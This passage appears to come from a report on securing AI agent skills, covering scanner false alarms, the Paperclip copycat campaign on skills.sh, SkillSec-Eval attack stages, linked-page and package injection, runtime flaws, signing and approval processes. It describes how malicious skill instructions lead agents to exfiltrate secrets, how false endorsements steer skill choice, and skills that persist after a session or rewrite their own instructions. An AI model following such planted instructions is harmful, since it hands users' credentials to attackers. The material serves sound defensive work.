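Holzbauer and colleagues also claim that about 96% of the flagged skills belong to repositories whose documentation and code align with them, but this figure depends on generous scoring. A repository that the model doesn't consider malicious automatically gets 40 points for its code, which contribute 28 points to the combined score. An average result for age, popularity and similar factors adds about 13. The total of about 41 is above the cut-off of 40 for a poor fit, even if the model finds no similarity between the skill and the project. Measured separately, the subject matched well in only 45.9% of cases and the code in only 9.9%.

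Even so, context probably removes many false alarms, and it costs only about $24 for the whole sample. It seems most useful for deciding which flagged skills a person should read first. A registry that used it to clear skills automatically would be trusting text that an attacker may have written.

### False alarms, missed attacks and base rates

Some false alarms have simple causes. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner reported code injection when a Python script prepared an ordinary text search, because the command's name includes the word "compile". The scanner also treated example passwords in documentation as leaks, and a routine command for clearing temporary files as destructive. They estimate that at most 1.1% of its alarms pointed to malicious skills. This assumes that the 157 malicious skills they found were the only ones in the collection, so the true share could be higher.

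Better rules would prevent many of these mistakes, but as the estimate for SkillDetonate showed, even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. That estimate used Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.16%. Now take the same scanner, with 87% detection and 2% false alarms, and the 0.3% of skills that ClawScan labelled malicious on ClawHub. Out of 100,000 skills:

- 300 are malicious, and the scanner catches 261 of them.
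- 99,700 are harmless, and the scanner flags 1,994 of them.
- The scanner raises 2,255 alarms, of which 261 are correct.

So about 12% of the alarms are correct. As a formula:

P(malicious | alarm) = (0.003 × 0.87) / (0.003 × 0.87 + 0.997 × 0.02) ≈ 0.12

The 12% is only a rough guide. According to Help Net Security, the 87% comes from real malicious skills and the 2% from a synthetic benchmark. Harmless skills on a registry may well be more varied than those in the benchmark. The share of malicious skills matters even more, as the same scanner's results at other published rates show:

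| Share of skills that are malicious | Source of the rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Liu and colleagues | 6.5% |
| 0.3% | ClawScan's verdicts | 12% |
| 1.9% | Snyk's confirmed payloads | 46% |
| 12% | Koi's audit during ClawHavoc | 86% |

An alarm during a wave of malicious uploads is therefore much more likely to be correct than the same alarm in a quiet month. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, the scanner can wrongly flag only about one harmless skill in 380 for half of its alarms to be correct.

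A registry could also require a second scanner to confirm each alarm. If the second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 85% of the confirmed alarms would be correct, but the number of missed malicious skills would rise from 39 to about 73. The mistakes probably are related, though, since a legitimate tool for testing passwords is likely to set off both scanners.

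In the example with one scanner, a skill that passes has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 333 before the scan. This estimate assumes that attackers make no special effort to avoid detection. Scanners miss many malicious skills that attackers have disguised.

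## Risks that arise after a skill is approved

Suppose an auditor approves the corrected version of Minute Taker, the invented skill that posts meeting minutes to a team's chat. The approval covers only the skill's files, packages and linked pages as they were that day, in an agent set up like the auditor's. Any of these can change soon afterward without any visible change to the approval.

The usual protection is to pin the skill to a hash, but a hash of the skill's folder detects only some of the changes that matter.

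| What changes | Who can change it | Does the folder's hash change? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | The publisher, or someone who has taken over the account | Yes | Pinning, and rechecking each update |
| A linked page | Whoever controls the page | No | Copying the text into the skill |
| A package without a fixed version | The package's publisher | No | Pinning the package too |
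| Ownership of the repository | The old owner, or someone who claims an abandoned name | Not until the new owner edits the files | A registry that hosts its own copies |
| The agent | Its developer, or a user who switches models | No | Isolation, and repeating the tests |
| The other installed skills | The user | No | A check at each installation, and runtime monitoring |

### The campaign on skills.sh

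Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes an attacker who waited for skills to become popular before making them harmful. The skills were copies of the ones that come with Paperclip, a popular AI tool.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates a look-alike organisation on GitHub and copies Paperclip's repository into it |
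| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs, while the skill files are still identical to the real ones |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds harmful setup instructions to the skills, which reach eighth place on the 24-hour trending list |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove the listings and repositories |

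When an agent followed the new instructions, it ran a program that searched more than 100 places on the machine for passwords, access keys and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

A scanner that passed the skill files on 5 July would have been correct. An auditor who also checked the publisher would have had a better chance of detecting the campaign, because the account was impersonating Paperclip from the first day. The campaign is therefore evidence for checking provenance as well as rechecking files.

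The harmful instructions stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. In the same month, the attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, and researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that defenders watch new code packages much more closely than edits to a skill's text. Finding the packages didn't immediately end their use, as PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July.

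### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the campaign affected, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* has the install figure in its headline, where readers could mistake it for a count of victims.

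The total sums the install counts of several skills from the same repository. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and six skills together had 46,600, an average of almost 7,800 each. This suggests that people usually installed all six at once. If that continued, 1.7 million installs would mean about 283,000 installations of the set, which is consistent with the nearly 300,000 installs that Zenity Labs later saw on individual skills.

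Even 283,000 would not equal the number of people who installed the set, because one developer may install it on several machines and an automated build system may install it again on every run. Attackers can also inflate the counters. Li and colleagues cite coordinated campaigns in which automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and left positive reviews, although Zenity Labs doesn't report this for the Paperclip copies.

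Not every install leads to a theft, because people who installed the skills before 11 July received clean files, and later users were at risk only if their agent followed the setup instructions. Zenity Labs advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and otherwise as exposed and in need of investigation. The install counter may also miss some victims, such as people who copied the skills from another repository.

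### Pinning and the fixes it blocks

A user who had pinned one of these skills on 5 July would not have received the harmful instructions six days later. Pinning is easy to set up, but it blocks security fixes as well as attacks, a tradeoff OWASP describes under AST07 (Update Drift).

Many users have in effect pinned a skill without choosing to, because they copied its files. In *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills on GitHub, 50.5% of the files are exact copies of another file. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used repository histories to trace who copied skills from whom, and found that only 20.9% of copies pick up a later edit of their source. For comparison, he cites research in which copied code files received upstream security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases.

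People who reuse a skill can miss later updates to the original. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined 2,462 reused skills in personal repositories and found that 1,295 never changed after their owners adopted them. The originals of about 520 of those (40.2%) had since received at least one update.

A company that pins every skill to a fixed version misses later updates. This may matter less than it seems, because *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) concludes that changes made for security reasons rarely bring an observable reduction in risk. The company is still exposed, though, when a missed update fixes a serious flaw that attackers already know about.

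Reviewing updates takes some work because most of them change a rule or procedure, according to *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which traces 3,159 skills in 856 repositories. Developers who revise a skill are also more likely than usual to change the agent's configuration, including its standing instructions, in the same commit, so a reviewer who compares only the two versions of SKILL.md could miss part of the change. Seddik also found that modified copies gain the ability to run commands more often than they lose it, mainly because their owners adopt a different version. A program can easily list new commands and permissions, and a reviewer should probably look at those first.

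### SkillSec-Eval and the cost of rechecking updates

A registry can treat every update as a new submission and scan it again. Badhe and Tiwari measured how well this works as part of SkillSec-Eval, a set of experiments on five stages of a skill's life. They took 327 harmless skills from a public registry, in 15 groups by function, and created attacks for each stage. Because the skills in a group do similar things, a malicious skill has to compete with realistic alternatives.

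| Stage | What counts as a successful attack | Baseline | With the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | The registry accepts a malicious skill | 52.9% | 7.9% |
| Retrieval | A malicious skill is among the five that the agent considers | 31.8% to 93.2% | 7.8% to 26.6% |
| Planner selection | The agent chooses the malicious skill | 4.7% to 45.6% | 0% to 8.7% |
| Execution | The attack reaches the protected action or outside address it was aiming for | 100% | 23% |
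| Evolution | The registry accepts a malicious update | 100% | 7.5% |

The ranges cover different types of attack. The baseline for admission is a set of fixed rules, and the proposed defence adds a language model to them. The baseline for execution and evolution has no checks, so the 100% for updates does not measure how clever the attacks were.

The most effective attack on the agent's choice of skill was a false endorsement such as "Official Skill", which worked in 45.6% of cases. Direct instructions to the model worked in only 4.7%. An agent may therefore choose a newer skill over an approved one that hasn't changed, because the newer skill is advertised more persuasively.

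For updates, the defence verifies the publisher, restricts which packages the skill may import and measures how far the new instructions differ in meaning from the old ones. It caught 92.5% of malicious updates but also flagged 37% of harmless ones, often because a legitimate rewrite had changed the text a lot.

If one update in 1,000 is malicious, then in 10,000 updates this defence would catch about nine of the ten malicious ones and flag about 3,700 harmless ones, so reviewers would see roughly 400 harmless updates for every attack caught. A registry could reduce the work by reviewing only flagged updates that also add a permission or an outside address, but it would then miss attacks that add neither.

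The admission check has a similar drawback, since it rejected 20% of harmless skills. Badhe and Tiwari don't report how often the defences at retrieval, planner selection and execution raise false alarms.

They conclude that no single defence is enough, and that later stages can't reliably make up for a missing defence. This is plausible, but they tested each stage separately and never ran the whole chain. Multiplying the success rates would not show how the whole chain performs, because the defences' mistakes are probably related.

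The study lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model in the setup for the planner experiment, but the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash in the description of the results. If the older model made the choices, current agents might do better. The study also leaves out attacks that develop slowly over a skill's history, although these are a large part of the worry about updates.

### Linked pages and outside packages

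A hash covers the links in a skill's files but not the linked pages, which can change after a scan. In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported that a harmless test skill with such a link had passed every scanner the firm tried and reached about 26,000 agents. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, attributes the 26,000 figure to AIR itself.

Rescanning the linked page helps only if the harmful text is there during the scan. The most reliable control is to copy the text into the skill's folder, where the hash covers it and a reviewer can read it. But the copy will go out of date, and a skill meant to fetch the latest documentation can't work this way. For such a skill, the user can limit the sites it may contact and require the agent to ask before it runs any command from a page. The user is still exposed if someone breaks into an approved site and the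 user approves the command without reading it.

Packages are easier to pin, because developers already have tools to fix the version and hash of everything a program installs. But an auditor can't pin or scan a package that doesn't exist yet. Li and colleagues cite skills with instructions to run packages whose names an AI system had invented and attackers later registered.

A skill that depends on a nonexistent package should fail its audit. Checking that the name exists is not enough, because Zenity found hundreds of reserved, empty package names that, according to TechRadar, attackers were keeping for later use. An auditor should approve a specific release of the package whose contents someone has examined.

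Pinning packages requires the same upkeep as pinning skills, and it doesn't cover packages that the agent decides to install during a task. To prevent those installs, the user has to restrict what the agent may install or where it may connect.

### Abandoned repositories

Some registries only index skills and leave the files on GitHub, so whoever controls the repository also controls what new users receive. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the final version of a study of 238,180 skills, reports seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over by claiming the old account name. Registries listed 121 skills from these repositories, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory.

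This is about one in a thousand listings on each registry. Most of the skills had few users, with a median of 25 downloads on skills.sh, but one had more than 1,000 recorded installs. The true number of vulnerable repositories is probably higher, because the researchers had to test account names by hand and checked only repositories with at least five stars on GitHub. They reserved the seven account names so that nobody else could use them, and told the registries. They don't report that anyone had exploited the weakness.

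Listings also become outdated in other ways. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills listed by registries were no longer in the repositories the listings pointed to. A registry page can therefore show a verdict for files that no longer exist or that someone has since replaced.

A takeover is particularly dangerous for people who already use the skill. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker with a lookalike skill has to trick someone into installing it, whereas one who hijacks a repository can deliver the attack as a routine update to users who already trust it. A pinned copy protects those users, but new users have no earlier version to compare with.

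Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that registries distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does. A registry that does this has to pay for storage, take responsibility for what it hosts and get each new version from the author. It also has to protect publishers' accounts well, because an attacker who takes over an account can upload a new version directly.

### The agent that runs the skill

A sound skill can still do damage if the agent handles it badly. A layer of ordinary software called the runtime sits between the model and the computer. It loads skills, builds the model's prompts, calls tools and checks permissions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this layer in OpenClaw.

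An audit can describe a skill accurately and still be wrong that it is safe to run, because the runtime may have faults of its own. For example, a faulty runtime may run a harmless skill's setup step before checking whether the user allows it. Or a sandbox may confine the shell correctly while the part of the runtime that finds tools looks outside the sandbox. The whole runtime has the same access to the machine as the agent, so nothing inside the runtime limits the damage from a fault in one part.

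Zhang and colleagues collected 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. They kept the 446 for which they could recover the faulty code. GitHub's records rate 12 of these as critical and 134 as high. The flaws fall into five groups:

- **Prompt handling:** outside text reaches the model as if it were a trusted instruction.
- **Tool and skill execution:** a crafted input changes which command runs or which file it touches.
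- **Permission and isolation:** an action reaches further into the computer than it should.
- **Network and communication:** the agent contacts the wrong address or writes a secret into a log.
- **Authentication and authorisation:** the agent doesn't properly check who is asking.

The most common type of flaw, with 77 cases, was a way to bypass an authorisation check. Few of these flaws would have been visible to someone reading a skill.

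The team then used the 229 advisories published before April to write rules for two established code analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested the rules on the 217 advisories published later. The rules raised the share of flaws found from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL. These figures somewhat overstate the rules' performance, because any warning in a file that the later fix changed counted as a success, even if it concerned a different problem.

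On a recent copy of OpenClaw, each analyser produced about 3,500 or more warnings. The researchers examined 25 from each analyser, and only three in each sample (12%) were correct. They chose the samples to represent many different rules, so 12% isn't a good estimate for all the warnings, but it is still a clear sign that nobody should use the rules without a person or another program to sort the results.

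The advisories show that OpenClaw has had many flaws, but not that attackers often exploited them, and users who install updates get the fixes. Zhang and colleagues studied only OpenClaw, though other agents have the same kinds of components and may have similar flaws.

Users can also change the agent by switching its model. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reports a test of one risky series of steps on three Anthropic models. Haiku carried out the steps, Sonnet refused, and Opus 4.7 only downloaded a file. An auditor who tested with Sonnet would have learned little about the risk to a user running Haiku.

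Companies can repeat the most important tests after each major update or change of model, though this costs more with every model they use. They can also run the agent in a container with only the files and credentials it needs, which protects better against flaws that nobody has found yet. But isolation doesn't protect what is inside the container, including the email and files that people connect because they want the agent to use them.

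### The skills installed beside it

After Minute Taker is approved, the team might install another skill that publishes updates from the chat channel on the team's website. Together, the two skills could put confidential minutes online.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) represents this as a graph for a given task, h:

G_h = (V, E_h)

V is the set of installed skills, and E_h is the set of links the agent might use in that task, each leading from one skill's output to the next skill's input. The risk of a path through the graph depends on how likely the agent is to follow it and how much harm that would do. An auditor can therefore treat the link from Minute Taker to the website skill as harmless when the team asks for a list of tasks, but dangerous when the team asks the agent to publish the week's news.

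A new skill creates links with those already installed, so the natural time to check is at each installation. A user with 20 skills who adds another has only 20 new pairs to examine. *When Safe Skills Collide* includes an installation check based on a method used to analyse 13 million pairs of Android apps. Like SkillProbe's rules, the check finds only known types of danger. It can also wrongly identify what a skill can do, and because it examines pairs, it misses harm that requires three skills.

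Runtime monitoring can catch some of the remaining risks because it checks each action before the agent takes it. In SkillSec-Eval, it reduced successful attacks to 23%, and those tested included dangerous combinations of individually harmless skills. The monitor needs rules for which data may go where, and it has to inspect every tool call. Badhe and Tiwari's monitor tracked sensitive data correctly in only two thirds of cases.

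### Withdrawing a skill

A registry can remove an approved skill once someone discovers that it is harmful. Vercel and Microsoft did so within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. But removal only stops new installs, and TechRadar notes that users have to delete the copies already on their machines by hand.

Seddik traced one skill, a set of web design guidelines, to 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying. When someone changed one copy in a group of identical copies, all the others received the same change in only 11.1% of cases. A warning added to the original skill would therefore probably reach few of the people using copies.

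A registry could publish the hashes of withdrawn skills and have agents refuse any match. This would block exact copies, including old releases whose hashes and signatures are still valid, but it would miss edited copies. *From Registry to Repository* found that 47.4% of reused skills had changed since adoption.

Seddik recommends that platforms distribute a reference to a particular version of a skill instead of a copy. The version would stay fixed until the user accepted a new one, and the registry could mark it as withdrawn. Withdrawal would protect users only if the agent checked the skill's status before loading it. Those checks could show the registry's operator which skills people use, and the agent would need a rule for when it can't connect. Blocking the skill would stop people's work during an outage, while loading it without a check could let a withdrawn skill run.

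Since withdrawing a skill reaches so few copies, it also makes sense to review the most copied sources early. In Seddik's data, reviewing the 100 repositories that his model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. "High-risk" here means a skill has dangerous capabilities, not that it is malicious. Even a ranking chosen with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of the adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills.

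Deleting a harmful skill doesn't undo what it has done. An attacker who has copied a cloud password can keep using it until the owner changes it, so Zenity Labs advises replacing every credential the agent could reach unless the user can show that the malicious program didn't run. That requires logs, and logging must be on before the attack.

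## Signatures, organisational approval and certification

Hashes, signatures and transparency logs can help a company check whether a skill found on an employee's machine is the approved copy and who made it. The company has to keep its own records of who agreed to the skill's use. A certificate is mostly useful for judging the people involved.

### A signed skill that leaks passwords

Version 1.0.0 of Minute Taker, the invented skill from the worked audit, sends its author every environment variable when a chat channel doesn't exist. Suppose the author properly signs and publishes that version.

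The author's software first computes a hash h from the folder, then uses a private key to make a signature σ, which anyone with the matching public key can check:

h = H(folder)

σ = Sign(private key, h)

Verify(public key, h, σ) = true

Changing one character in the folder changes its hash, so the check fails. The registry records the hash, version and date in its transparency log.

| Check | What a pass proves | What the user needs from elsewhere | Minute Taker 1.0.0 |
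|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The folder matches the one from which somebody computed the hash | The correct hash | Pass |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this folder | The right public key, and knowledge of whose it is | Pass |
| Transparency log | The registry publicly recorded this release | Confidence that everyone sees the same log | Pass |

The hash, signature and log checks all give correct results, even though the skill leaks passwords. The checks become more useful once somebody discovers the leak, because investigators can then use the hash to find exact copies, look for other skills signed with the same key, and see in the log when the release appeared.

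OWASP compares its proposed log to Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates. Such logs work because outsiders watch them. A publisher who sees a release they never made knows that somebody else has their account. OWASP's sample code for checking a log is weaker because it accepts a skill if the hash matches any entry, so a release that the registry has since withdrawn could still pass. It also accepts the server's reply without proof that other users receive the same one.

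A hash protects users only if the installer checks it. According to an advisory in the OSV vulnerability database, OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.1 could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing their integrity data. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.8.

### How NVIDIA signs skills

NVIDIA signs agent skills using the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which can cover a whole directory tree. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature is a separate file in the skill's folder and by default covers everything else there. Strict verification should fail if somebody has added a file since the skill was signed.

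NVIDIA prefers strict verification for production, but the sample commands in its announcement of verified skills include an option to ignore unsigned files. A developer who uses these commands can check whether the signed files are intact, but not whether the folder contains extra files.

The user also needs NVIDIA's root certificate to check the signature, and is instructed to download it from the same GitHub repository that hosts the skills. An attacker who took over the repository could therefore replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together, and a new user's check would pass. A company can avoid this by confirming the certificate once through another channel and keeping its own copy.

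### What "NVIDIA-verified" means

NVIDIA's announcement defined a verified skill as one that is cataloged, scanned, signed and documented. The current documentation adds "evaluated", which the announcement described as the next layer. A buyer who relies on the label should therefore check that the skill comes with an evaluation report.

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out the process for a release:

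1. SkillSpector scans the skill, and the publisher fixes each high-risk finding or records why it is acceptable.
2. A second check looks for skills in the catalogue that already do the same job.
3. Agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill.
4. The author completes a skill card, and somebody reviews it.
5. NVIDIA signs the folder and publishes the signature with it.
6. The user, or the user's build system, verifies the signature before installation.

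The third step measures correctness, security, discoverability, effectiveness and efficiency. NVIDIA considers a skill unready if it doesn't improve the agent's performance, however well it does on security. This requirement is sensible because even a useless skill brings some risk. But the publisher supplies the test tasks and could choose ones that suit the skill, so a reviewer should read the tasks too.

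The security scan leaves out the artefact and evaluation folders, but NVIDIA's signature covers them by default, so a file can be signed without being scanned. This may be harmless in most skills, but an agent can open any file in the skill's folder if the instructions point to it. In its signing guide, NVIDIA does tell publishers to scan the complete directory, which is safer.

### Skill cards

A skill card records what a skill does, who is accountable for it, who should use it, what it produces and what could go wrong. It also covers the licence, the version and the countries where the publisher intends people to use it. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* recommends listing specific risks, each with a way to reduce it. For example, "The skill uses APIs" is too vague, and NVIDIA's better version names the data that the skill sends, the service that receives it and the information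 that must be left out.

A useful entry for the corrected Minute Taker might be, "The skill posts minutes to one channel, where every member can read them. Do not use it for personnel or client meetings." A team could act on that without reading any code.

The card is weaker evidence than the rest of the release because much of it is the author's own account. NVIDIA considers a card finished if someone who hasn't yet looked at the code can tell from it what the skill is for, who owns it, what it produces, what could go wrong and what evidence supports the release. A well-written false card could pass that test. For example, if Minute Taker's author wanted the passwords, the card would leave out the crash report.

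NVIDIA claims in its announcement that a card for its route-planning skill makes a manual audit at each install unnecessary. Its checklist for users contains better advice, which is to review the card and the scan report before enabling a skill. The card is a good place to start a review, and it includes a contact for when something breaks.

### What registries check about publishers

ClawHub checks that an account may use its chosen owner name. It also requires a plugin's package name to match that owner, so only someone with access to the @openclaw account can publish @openclaw/dronzer.

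OpenClaw also offers "trusted publishing" for packages. ClawHub accepts proof from GitHub that a release came from a particular repository and workflow, so the publisher doesn't have to store a long-lived password on GitHub. However, ClawHub's standard workflow for publishing skills from a repository still uses a stored token. Anyone who stole the token could presumably publish under the owner's name until somebody revoked it.

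If a stranger has taken an organisation's name, the rightful owner can file a claim, but only after noticing the problem. OpenClaw lists evidence that can support the claim, such as GitHub history, official documentation and proof of control over a web domain.

Users can run a "verify" command on a ClawHub skill, but a skill can pass without confirmed provenance. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, a skill passes if it has a generated skill card, ClawHub hasn't blocked it as malware and ClawScan's verdict is clean. Provenance is a separate field, which reads "unavailable" unless ClawHub itself found and stored the exact GitHub source.

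OpenClaw's verification command reads a stored scan and doesn't start a new one. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes the result as a decision by ClawHub's server. NVIDIA's verification instead compares the files on the user's machine with a signature. A company that requires "verified skills" should therefore specify which check it means.

OpenClaw skips its usual check of a release's trust status when the skill comes from an official publisher. Users of these skills see fewer warnings, but the publishers' accounts become more valuable to attackers.

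Skills that OpenClaw finds through skills.sh carry the label "Not scanned by ClawHub", even after updates. ClawHub fetches these skills from a fixed GitHub commit, so users know which files they are getting, but they still have to check who owns the repository. The attacker in the Paperclip campaign used a look-alike GitHub organisation to get skills onto skills.sh's trending list.

An identity badge would make it harder to impersonate Paperclip. GitHub gives one to publishers in its app marketplace that have proved they own a domain, confirmed an email address and required two-factor authentication. GitHub warns that it doesn't inspect their code, so Minute Taker's author could qualify for a badge while the skill leaked passwords.

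### An organisation's approval process

Many companies probably have no process for approving skills. OWASP cites a Cisco report in which only 34% of enterprises had security controls specific to AI.

OWASP recommends an inventory that gives each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan status. These fields identify the copy, but they don't record why the company has it or what it may touch. A fuller entry for Minute Taker might look like this:

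| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Copy | Version 1.0.1, with hashes for the folder and the package it uses |
| Source | The publisher's account and the exact commit |
| Owner | The operations manager |
| Purpose | Minutes of the weekly team meeting |
| Permitted data | Transcripts in one folder, with no personnel or client meetings |
| Permitted tools | Python, and a chat token that can post to one channel |
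| Updates | The owner and a security reviewer approve each one |
| Withdrawal | The IT desk removes the skill and cancels the token |
| Next review | In six months, or after a change of model |

The skill's owner should be someone who can decide that the company no longer needs it. If the only name on record is the installer's, the skill may keep running with that person's credentials after they leave. Giving the agent its own account with limited access avoids this.

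The company needs to enforce the limits on data and tools outside the inventory. A chat token that can post to only one channel restricts the agent even if the agent ignores its instructions. The "no client meetings" rule depends on people keeping those transcripts out of the folder, so the company might use a separate folder that only the operations team can add files to.

An inventory also has to include skills that nobody installed. Agents can write and update their own skills in OpenClaw's Skill Workshop, and each change applies immediately after OpenClaw saves the previous version. An approval process that starts with an installation request would miss these skills. OpenClaw lists recent changes and shows whether an agent or a user made them, so the skill's owner or a security reviewer can check the list regularly. Skills that staff install from Git or a local folder also need regular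 checks, because OpenClaw's update command tracks only those from ClawHub.

OpenClaw can enforce an approval decision through an install policy, which allows a skill, warns the user or blocks the installation. After a warning, the user has to type the skill's name, and OpenClaw evaluates the skill again before installing it. The options that force an installation or acknowledge a warning can't override a block. However, the policy gives a company little protection if its staff can edit it.

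A company can also host approved copies of skills on a private registry. Staff install from a short list, and a new public release doesn't reach them until somebody adds it. The company has to keep the list current, or people will go back to the public registry. JFrog offers a private registry in open beta that is compatible with ClawHub's protocol.

For updates, the reviewer should compare the whole folder with the approved version and check the inventory entry again. If Minute Taker starts to summarise email, its old approval no longer covers what it does, even if the new code is sound. OWASP also suggests that two people approve emergency updates, which seems worthwhile because an attacker could convincingly present a malicious update as an urgent security fix.

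Withdrawing a skill is easy to get wrong. Removing one from OpenClaw's personal skill library keeps the revisions that sessions have already selected, so the company also has to detach the skill from those sessions. It then has to cancel the skill's credentials and check for copies elsewhere. A practice run with a harmless skill would show how long this takes and which machines people forgot.

### A classroom study of approval decisions

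Reviewers also need to know what they are approving. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) treat the review of a skill as an authorisation decision. They taught a two-session activity to 12 undergraduates and 10 graduate students in cybersecurity courses at the University of Washington Tacoma.

Students examined three useful skills. Each had a harmless script and a risk in its instructions or settings:

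- A reminder skill added text to its own SKILL.md, which could change how the agent behaved in later sessions. Saving the reminders to another file would fix this.
- A maintenance skill treated related follow-up actions as already approved. The fix was to list every action that it could take without asking.
- A to-do skill kept running after the user's session ended. Students could make this optional and add an end date.

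For each skill, students wrote down a first recommendation: approve, require changes or reject. Then they ran a scanner, Agent Audit, which produced exactly one finding per skill. They revised their recommendations and discussed them in groups. Wen and colleagues wanted students to use the scanner's finding as evidence and still make their own decision, but they saw some students merely report the finding.

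Eleven of the 22 students completed surveys before and after the activity. At the start, seven of them said they would rely on other people's judgement when assessing new software, by looking at its source, earlier reviews or compliance with policy. Five said they would check for excessive access, and only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions.

Afterwards, six respondents said that auditing a skill means checking how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. One wrote that "the code can be completely harmless while the skill instructions define dangerous behavior". Another learned only from the scanner that a setting would keep the agent running in the background.

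Their confidence also rose. Their average rating for being able to apply an audit workflow went from 2.7 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. The number who agreed that they could decide what should happen before a skill is installed rose from six to all eleven.

This is weak evidence that the students became better reviewers. The respondents were volunteers from two courses with the same instructor, and there was no comparison group. Wen and colleagues can't show whether anyone's recommendations improved, because they didn't collect the worksheets as research data. None of the three skills was safe as written, so a student who had only learned to distrust every skill would have done well.

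Two of the risks also involved the settings "always" and "persistence", which the published Agent Skills format doesn't define. The effect of these settings depends on the agent that loads the skill, so a real reviewer would have to look up how that agent handles them.

The method is still worth copying. A company could ask reviewers to write a recommendation before they see any scan results, which makes it harder for them to leave the decision to the scanner. The "Require changes" option is useful too, because the reviewer has to name the sentence or setting that is wrong. I'd add one safe skill and one with dangerous code to the training set.

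### What the formal schemes assess

Seven of the eleven students first looked for someone else's judgement, which a certificate provides formally. Established certification schemes mostly apply to something larger than a skill.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. STAR for AI is a Cloud Security Alliance programme for organisations that provide or use AI services. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents. The table compares STAR for AI and AIUC-1, as they stood after their launch in 2025, with NVIDIA's label.

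| Scheme | Thing assessed | Evidence | Assessor | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits and records of how staff apply them | A certification body | Every three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| STAR for AI | An organisation's controls over its AI services | A questionnaire on AI controls; the higher level also uses ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation itself, or an outside assessor at the higher level | Yearly for the self-assessment |
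| AIUC-1 | An agent product and the company's controls around it | Documents and technical tests of the agent | An independent auditor | Yearly, with tests at least every quarter |
| NVIDIA-verified | A release of one skill | Scan, evaluation, skill card and signature | NVIDIA | No fixed period; the signature covers one release |

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask whether a company has a process for approving outside components and whether staff follow it. A company could pass the audit and still approve the leaking version of Minute Taker by mistake. The certificate makes it more likely that somebody is responsible for correcting the mistake, but it isn't evidence about the skill's files.

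AIUC-1 comes closer because testers try out an actual agent, but their result depends on the configuration they tested. If a customer installs Minute Taker a week later, the agent has new instructions, a script and a chat token that weren't part of the test. A buyer should ask whether the tests included third-party skills and whether the certificate covers agents with skills that customers have added.

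None of these three schemes certifies individual skills. NVIDIA's label looks much like certification because it applies to a named release and has published criteria. The important difference is that NVIDIA assesses skills from its own product teams. It can vouch for them, but a customer who wants an independent opinion will need another assessor.

NIST's work on agent security is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing AI agents. OWASP calls the request a formal acknowledgement that governing agent security is an unsolved problem for companies. In February, NIST followed with an agent standards initiative and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive permission to act.

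If each agent had its own identity and narrow permissions, a company could limit what a bad skill reached. But a request for information and a concept paper contain no requirements that anyone could certify a skill against.

### Skills and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software that companies supply on the EU market. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents starts in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027.

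The Act doesn't mention agent skills specifically, and whether it applies probably depends on the skill. It defines software as consisting of computer code, so a SKILL.md that contains only plain-language instructions may not qualify. That would exclude most skills on ClawHub if a supplier published them separately. The Act also covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which would exclude many free skills by hobbyists.

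If a company sells a skill with scripts to EU customers, the skill is much more likely to be covered. The company's duties would then include assessing risks, handling vulnerabilities and providing security updates. Manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most products, so a CE mark on such a skill wouldn't by itself mean that an independent auditor had examined it.

The Act may affect more skills through the products that include them. A company that sells an agent must take due care with third-party components, and it would be odd to check a bundled skill's script but not the text that tells the agent when to run it. It is less clear whether regulators will treat that text as part of the product, so a publisher with EU customers should get legal advice.

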